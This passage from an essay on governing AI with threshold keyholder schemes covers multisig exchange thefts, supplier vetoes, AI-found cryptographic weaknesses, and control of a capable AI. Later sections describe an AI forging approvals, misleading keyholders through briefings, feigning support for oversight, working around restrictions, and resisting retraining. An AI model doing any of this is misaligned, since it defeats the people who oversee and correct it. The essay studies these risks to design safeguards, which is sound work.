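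According to *Explained*, an analysis by the security firm Halborn, Drift had adopted the 2-of-5 rule and removed its waiting period only a few days earlier. After taking control, the attackers raised the withdrawal limits, made a worthless token count as collateral, and emptied the exchange in 31 withdrawals over 12 minutes.

Crowell & Moring recommend requiring a majority, such as three of five, and a delay of one to three days before major changes. If each member independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, raising the required approvals from two to three of five would cut the risk of capture from 8.1% to 0.86%. But Drift's members were deceived, and a trick that works on two people may well work on a third. The delay is the better protection, provided someone uses it to check what the change actually does.

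A governing AI needs the same two safeguards for its amendment power, and two more. Approvals should expire, so that nobody can collect signatures over several years and use them together. A proposal to shorten the waiting period should have to wait out the full existing period, so that a plotter cannot avoid the delay by abolishing it first.

Some amendments don't involve the keyholders. A legislature can repeal the law that created them, and the bodies that appoint them can choose more obedient successors. The maker of the firmware that counts signatures can change whose signatures count, as browser makers can for website certificates. Designers can spread these powers over bodies that don't answer to one another, and courts can review their use, but somebody will always be able to change the highest rule. The design should at least prevent them from doing so quickly or in secret.

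### One party that can stop everything

The same method finds the smallest group that can block a power. Under a 6-of-9 rule, four keyholders can block an update, but so can anyone else whose help every update needs. That includes whoever supplies electricity to the training machines and whoever runs the service that the brokers use to check each processor's report. In the arrangement that Trask and colleagues describe, the party that launches the protected machine has only one special privilege, the ability to switch it off, but that is enough to block everything that runs on the machine.

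If an update depends on five such suppliers, each available 99% of the time and independent of the others, at least one will be unavailable 4.9% of the time. If each keyholder is absent 10% of the time, too few will be available 0.83% of the time. Improving the keyholders' attendance would therefore help little. Adding an equally reliable substitute for each supplier would cut the 4.9% to 0.05%.

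A power company or cloud provider might also make demands, and the threat of cutting off service could be enough to get them taken seriously. Generators can keep the AI running for a few days, and a second site on a different grid can keep it running for much longer. Contracts can require a supplier to give a year's notice before ending service, and a law can treat the service as essential, as many countries do with hospitals' electricity. Neither a contract nor a law would stop a government that controls the supplier and wants the AI to fail.

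Designers often create vetoes without noticing. If the keyholders have promised never to sign without a report from one testing laboratory, that laboratory can block every update by not finishing its report. If they instead require favourable reports from any two of three laboratories, it takes two laboratories to block an update or to approve a bad one.

### Does splitting keys only move control?

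Bybit and Drift both support the pessimistic view that splitting keys just moves control somewhere less visible. Bybit's three signers all used one supplier's web page, and having three of them drew attention away from that supplier. *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this. It distinguishes a system whose parts are spread over many places from one that has no single centre of authority. In federated learning, a common way of training AI, the data stays on many separate devices, but they all depend on one central server.

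Counting participants doesn't show whether one person or body can still take control. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) describes a popular measure for blockchains, the Nakamoto coefficient, which is the smallest number of entities that together make at least 51% of the contributions. This number would stay the same even if all the entities used one software supplier. Similarly, counting the keyholders needed to approve an action would give a 6-of-9 group a score of six even if one company made all the hardware.

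The optimistic reply is that a few known points are easier to guard than many unknown ones. If only the chip maker and the data centre's operator can copy a model, rather than any of two hundred administrators, inspectors can concentrate on those two. Some of the remaining points are also easier to check than a keyholder's honesty. Under a 6-of-9 rule, it takes four honest keyholders to stop a bad update, but one honest outsider can expose a false copy of software that anyone can rebuild.

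More keys would help with some of the weak points and do nothing for others.

| Weak point | Would more keys help? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalties trained in early | No | Audits of training data, several developers |
| Whoever prepares requests | Only if keyholders use separate equipment | Independent testers, readable requests |
| Chip and module makers | For firmware updates, but not for flaws built into chips | Rebuildable software, rival makers that must agree |
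| First key ceremony | Yes, if every keyholder helps to create the key | Inspections, a ceremony before training |
| Backups and recovery | Yes | An audited list of every copy |
| Host state | Only for stored copies | Sites in several countries, law and treaties |
| Amendment power | Yes | Delays, courts, separate appointing bodies |
| Suppliers that can block | No | Substitutes, law |

The optimists have the better argument, but only for a system whose owners have listed the routes to control and assigned someone to guard each one. Otherwise, having nine keyholders may do harm by giving everyone a false sense of safety. A government could publish the size of the smallest group known to be able to exercise each power, and update it whenever a supplier or rule changed. A similar notice at Drift would have shown, a few days before the theft, that two people could now hand over control of the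 whole exchange with no delay.

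## Can keys bind an AI more capable than the keyholders?

A governing AI might well be better than its keyholders at mathematics, persuasion and planning. A 6-of-9 threshold would do little to restrain it if it could forge the keyholders' signatures, steer their decisions through its advice, or ignore their orders.

### Will the signatures hold?

AI has already begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found in July with one of the company's models. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affects systems in use. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the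 code against a weaker version of the scheme and watch it recover keys and sign messages.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include the ML-DSA signature. They are nevertheless rushing to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

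The joint statement does not name the affected algorithms, and CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* confirms that they remain undisclosed. Many outsiders suspect elliptic curves, especially those with keys of about 256 bits, such as P-256 and Curve25519. Elliptic curves are the mathematical groups behind most modern signatures.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda based this suspicion on an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December. It told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, but still allowed RSA, an older method, as a stopgap (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced because earlier NSA guidance already preferred RSA and a larger curve.

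Other evidence supports Valsorda. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Google is one of the companies that reported progress to the NSA, so it may know more than it can publish. Still, none of this shows how serious the weakness is.

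Cryptographers call a scheme broken when an attack takes noticeably fewer steps than it should, even if the attack is still impractical. Finding the private key for a 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. 10,000 chips each doing a billion steps a second would need about a billion billion years. On the same chips, an attack that took 2⁶⁴ steps would finish in three weeks, but one that took 2¹¹⁰ would still need about four trillion years.

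### What a broken signature does to nine keyholders

If attackers can calculate a private key from the public one, they don't need to bribe or threaten anybody. FROST is especially exposed because the whole group has one public key, so a higher threshold makes no difference. The FROST specification defines five versions of the scheme, four of which use curves of about 256 bits.

Collecting separate signatures helps a little, because the attacker has to break six keys instead of one. How much it helps depends on the attack. int08h wonders whether an attack would need many signatures from one device or a huge table computed once. Keyholders who sign only a few times a year would be fairly safe if it needs many signatures. With the table, breaking six keys might take hardly more work than breaking one.

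A better defence is for each keyholder to sign every approval twice, using two schemes that rest on different mathematics, and for the servers to require both signatures. Suppose each scheme has a 5% chance of being broken over the next decade, independently of the other. Requiring both then cuts the risk from 5% to 0.25%. Splitting the nine keyholders into three groups of three, each with its own scheme, would be worse. Breaking any two schemes would yield the six signatures needed, a risk of about 0.7%, and breaking just one would leave a plotter only three keyholders to corrupt.

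The second scheme would probably be ML-DSA, which has been studied for less time. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. On 30 November Anthropic had published another AI discovery, a theoretical quantum attack on ML-DSA and a related encryption method (Eddy, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*). The attack would need an absurdly large quantum computer, so it doesn't rule out using ML-DSA, but it is a reason not to rely on ML-DSA alone.

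Governments would have to add the second scheme before the first one fails. Servers accept new keys only if the order to install them carries valid signatures, so an attacker who can forge those signatures can install different keys. Governments would also have to remove the old keys, because Valsorda warns that signature checks are secure only when a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the best measure of readiness is the ability to change algorithms, not faith in any one of them. For a governing AI, choosing the algorithm is part of the amendment power, because whoever can switch the servers to a weak scheme can then forge the approvals.

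Secret sharing on its own would survive, since it doesn't rely on any hard mathematical problem. A split key could therefore still protect a stored copy of the weights, provided that the cipher on the file also held. But most systems around the shares depend on signatures or on vulnerable encryption:

- An attacker who could forge a chip maker's certificates could trick the key brokers with a fake chip, just as a dishonest maker could.
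- If the keyholders received their shares over the internet, a spy who recorded the traffic could decrypt it years later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Handing over the shares in person avoids the problem.

### Who learns of a weakness first?

Anyone with a secret way to forge signatures has the same power as someone holding six keys, so it matters who learns of the method first. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times story that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography work and confine any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency. A few days later, Reuters reported that Google had paused such work too. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for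 AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the Reuters story, reports that the agency is considering security clearances for the researchers and wants to see any significant findings first.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can expect mathematical discoveries to stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so a pause wouldn't stop adversaries from making them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. A short pause could still be worthwhile if it gave everyone time to replace their keys before a method of attack leaked.

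If nine countries shared a governing AI, an exclusive first look would be a serious problem, because the NSA could learn months before the other eight governments that the keyholders' signatures could be forged. A treaty could require any member that learned of such a weakness to warn the others immediately, although it would be hard to prove that a member had kept quiet.

The AI might also find a weakness first and tell nobody. One precaution is to have the servers accept updates only from a device that two guards carry into the building, so that the AI would need human help as well as a forged signature. Keyholders could also use the signatures described earlier that don't rely on any hard mathematical problem, but only enrolled devices could check them.

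### When the AI briefs the keyholders

Suppose the signatures are sound, and the AI proposes a change to how it calculates pensions. It has written the new code, and it also summarises the test results and answers the keyholders' questions. If the summary is misleading, all nine keyholders may honestly approve a harmful change because they all read it, so the AI can meet a 6-of-9 rule without persuading six people separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failures can become correlated when important institutions depend on shared models.

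Outside advisers are the obvious remedy. They might take 200 pension records at random and work out the payments by hand. If the new code gets 2% of pensions wrong, they have a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if it underpays just 50 people out of a million, perhaps the donors of one party, they have only a 1% chance. Random checks are likely to miss errors that target so few people, so the advisers should also check the groups that somebody would most want to harm or favour. All this assumes that the advisers choose the cases themselves, can get records that the AI hasn't prepared, and still know how to calculate a pension.

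A rival AI could read every line of the code and check all million pensions. For this to help, it must be nearly as capable as the governing AI and must not share its flaws or cooperate with it. Two models from one company might share flaws and cooperate. The keyholders also have to know what to do when the systems disagree. If one update in a hundred is harmful, and the rival flags 90% of harmful updates and 10% of harmless ones, only one warning in twelve will be right. After eleven false alarms, the keyholders may start ignoring the warnings. The rival should therefore have to point to something a person can check, such as a named pensioner who would lose money.

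Waiting periods give advisers and rival systems time to examine a change, but they help only if the problem can be found before the change takes effect. A hidden loyalty that does nothing until the next election would easily go unnoticed during a 30-day wait. The AI could also press the keyholders to skip the wait by claiming that pensions will fail tonight unless they approve a repair. They should never do so on the AI's word alone, so people who can check the payment system independently would need to confirm the emergency.

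These safeguards work best together because they fail for different reasons. Keyholders could also write down their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, which takes almost no effort. Every few months, independent testers could put a serious error in a practice briefing and count how many of the nine keyholders notice it. If only two did, the public would learn that it had far fewer than nine independent judges.

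People may slowly come to depend on the AI even if it never misleads anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a path on which people transfer important decisions to AI, gradually lose the ability to influence events, and end up with no realistic way to regain it. Delegation doesn't have to end this way if people keep real decision rights, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For keyholders, that means having their own staff and budget, and enough practice at saying no that a refusal doesn't cause a crisis.

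### Would the AI absorb the keyholders' power?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that anyone could stay in charge of a sufficiently capable AI. Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes AGI as "power-absorbing rather than power-granting". His later essay, *Control Inversion*, extends the argument to superintelligent agents. On this view, governments and companies that race to build such agents to gain power are making a mistake, because the agents would end up with the power.

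Nine keyholders might lose control through the AI's speed alone, even if nobody steals a key and the AI obeys every order. If the AI does a year's worth of human work every week, a month between meetings is like four years in an ordinary organisation. By the time they meet, the AI has made thousands of connected decisions, and reversing one might upset the rest. The keyholders could order it to slow down, but a country that gave its own AI more freedom would then pull ahead. They would be under constant pressure to approve more and examine less, until the AI was making all the decisions even though they still held every key.

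Aguirre does see a use for locks on chips. Besides issuing run permits, a regulator could use them to limit how fast a model runs or how many chips can be connected. A speed limit would directly address the problem of the monthly meeting. But Aguirre wants governments to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence and manage less extreme systems, which suggests that these controls are meant to keep AI governable rather than to govern a superintelligence.

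One reply is that an aligned AI, one that reliably does what its designers and the law intend, would want the rules to work. It could search updates for hidden loyalties, warn keyholders about a forged briefing, explain its decisions in plain language, and point out when they were approving things too quickly. Its greater ability would strengthen the quorum. This is a good reply to the idea that capable AI must take power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also accepts that extra resources or continued operation could help an AI achieve many different goals, but denies that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention.

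The weak point is verifying that the AI is aligned. Developers have seen current models work around restrictions, and a more capable model might be better at hiding it. An AI that only pretended to support the quorum would also offer to check updates and write briefings. The AI's help is therefore safest where people can verify the result, such as when an engineer can reproduce a flaw it found in the signature-counting software.

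| | Honest keyholders | Six corrupt keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| **AI that honours the rules** | Keys and AI support each other | The AI might refuse their orders |
| **AI that evades the rules** | Only locks outside the AI can help | Neither keys nor AI give protection |

A quorum is most useful against people who want to misuse an obedient AI. Its usefulness against a disobedient AI depends on locks that work without the AI's cooperation and keyholders who notice the disobedience in time. Aguirre's argument is strongest in this second case, because both become less likely as the gap in ability between the AI and the keyholders grows. The argument doesn't show that keys are useless for the weaker systems that might govern first.

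### An AI that can refuse

If six keyholders are corrupt, the AI could be the last obstacle. Davidson and colleagues propose a rule against helping with coups. A governing AI with this rule might refuse to cancel an election even if the order carried nine valid signatures. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers and clerks once provided, and it would work at once in every office and police station that used the AI.

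The AI may also refuse orders it ought to obey. Suppose it has wrongly concluded that a group of pensioners are frauds, and the keyholders vote to retrain it. The AI may think the keyholders are protecting fraud. It can also be mistaken about the law, and a plotter might deceive it with a fake court ruling. The more confidently it defends its idea of legitimate government, the harder that idea is to correct.

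A partial solution is to let the AI refuse tasks but not its own shutdown, retraining or replacement. It couldn't block those, because the orders would go to the servers and not to the model. If it declined to plan the arrest of opposition leaders, for example, it should do so openly, with reasons, instead of pretending to help and doing the job badly.

No design can fully separate the power to correct the AI's mistaken refusals from the power to remove its justified ones. If six honest keyholders can retrain the AI to correct a mistaken refusal, six corrupt ones can retrain it to remove a justified refusal, then repeat the order it refused. Forbidding that retraining would protect justified refusals but also preserve mistaken ones.

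The refusal would still delay the plotters, who would need to update the AI as well as give it an order. The update would have to go through independent tests, a public log and the 30-day wait. Testers could give each new version a fixed set of plainly illegal orders and publish any that it no longer refused. A refusal could also trigger a higher threshold, such as eight of nine keyholders, or review by a court. This seems a sensible use of the AI's judgement, since the AI raises an alarm but doesn't make the final decision.

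### Should the override ever expire?

Even after a governing AI has worked well for twenty years, there is an argument for keeping an override that lets people change it. Mistakes can stay hidden for decades, and values change. An AI that had faithfully served the voters of 1900 would have enforced many laws that their great-grandchildren found appalling. The argument against an override is that it gives people a reason to capture the keyholders. If the chance of capture is 1% each year, the chance that it happens at least once in 50 years is about 40%. The incentive also grows as the AI takes on more work.

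An override that expires might seem to solve this. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious fault that only the override can fix starts at 5% and halves every five years as engineers find the faults. It would fall below the 1% risk of capture after about twelve years. If capture and an uncorrected fault were equally harmful, the override should then end.

That calculation assumes that the faults will run out. New laws, new technology and new enemies would keep creating situations that the AI had never met, so the risk might level off at 3%, in which case the override would always be worth keeping. Giving up the override too soon also can't be undone, while people who keep it too long can still give it up later if nobody has captured it. If people had no other way to regain control, giving up the override would also fit the definition of permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*,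 which can apply even to people who survive and prosper.

Narrowing the override is more promising than abolishing it. One possible schedule is this:

| Years in service | What the keyholders can do |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Retrain the AI, change its instructions, override single decisions, stop it |
| 6–15 | Retrain it only to fix faults that independent testers have confirmed; stop it |
| 16 onwards | Stop it or restore an earlier approved version; anything else needs a new law and a public vote |

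Someone who captured the keyholders in year 20 could disrupt the country, perhaps badly, but couldn't turn the AI into a private army. The keyholders could still deal with a sudden malfunction. But an old version may be no better if the fault was there from the start, and a public vote could take months.

Letting the AI's mandate expire would be safer than letting the power to retrain it expire. If the power to retrain lapses unless six of the nine keyholders renew it, any four can make the AI uncorrectable by not voting, and an AI that wanted this outcome would have to mislead only four people. For example, the AI's authority over pensions and policing could instead end every ten years unless parliament renewed it, while the power to correct the AI would last as long as it was in office. Parliament could realistically refuse to renew only if the country could still manage without the AI.
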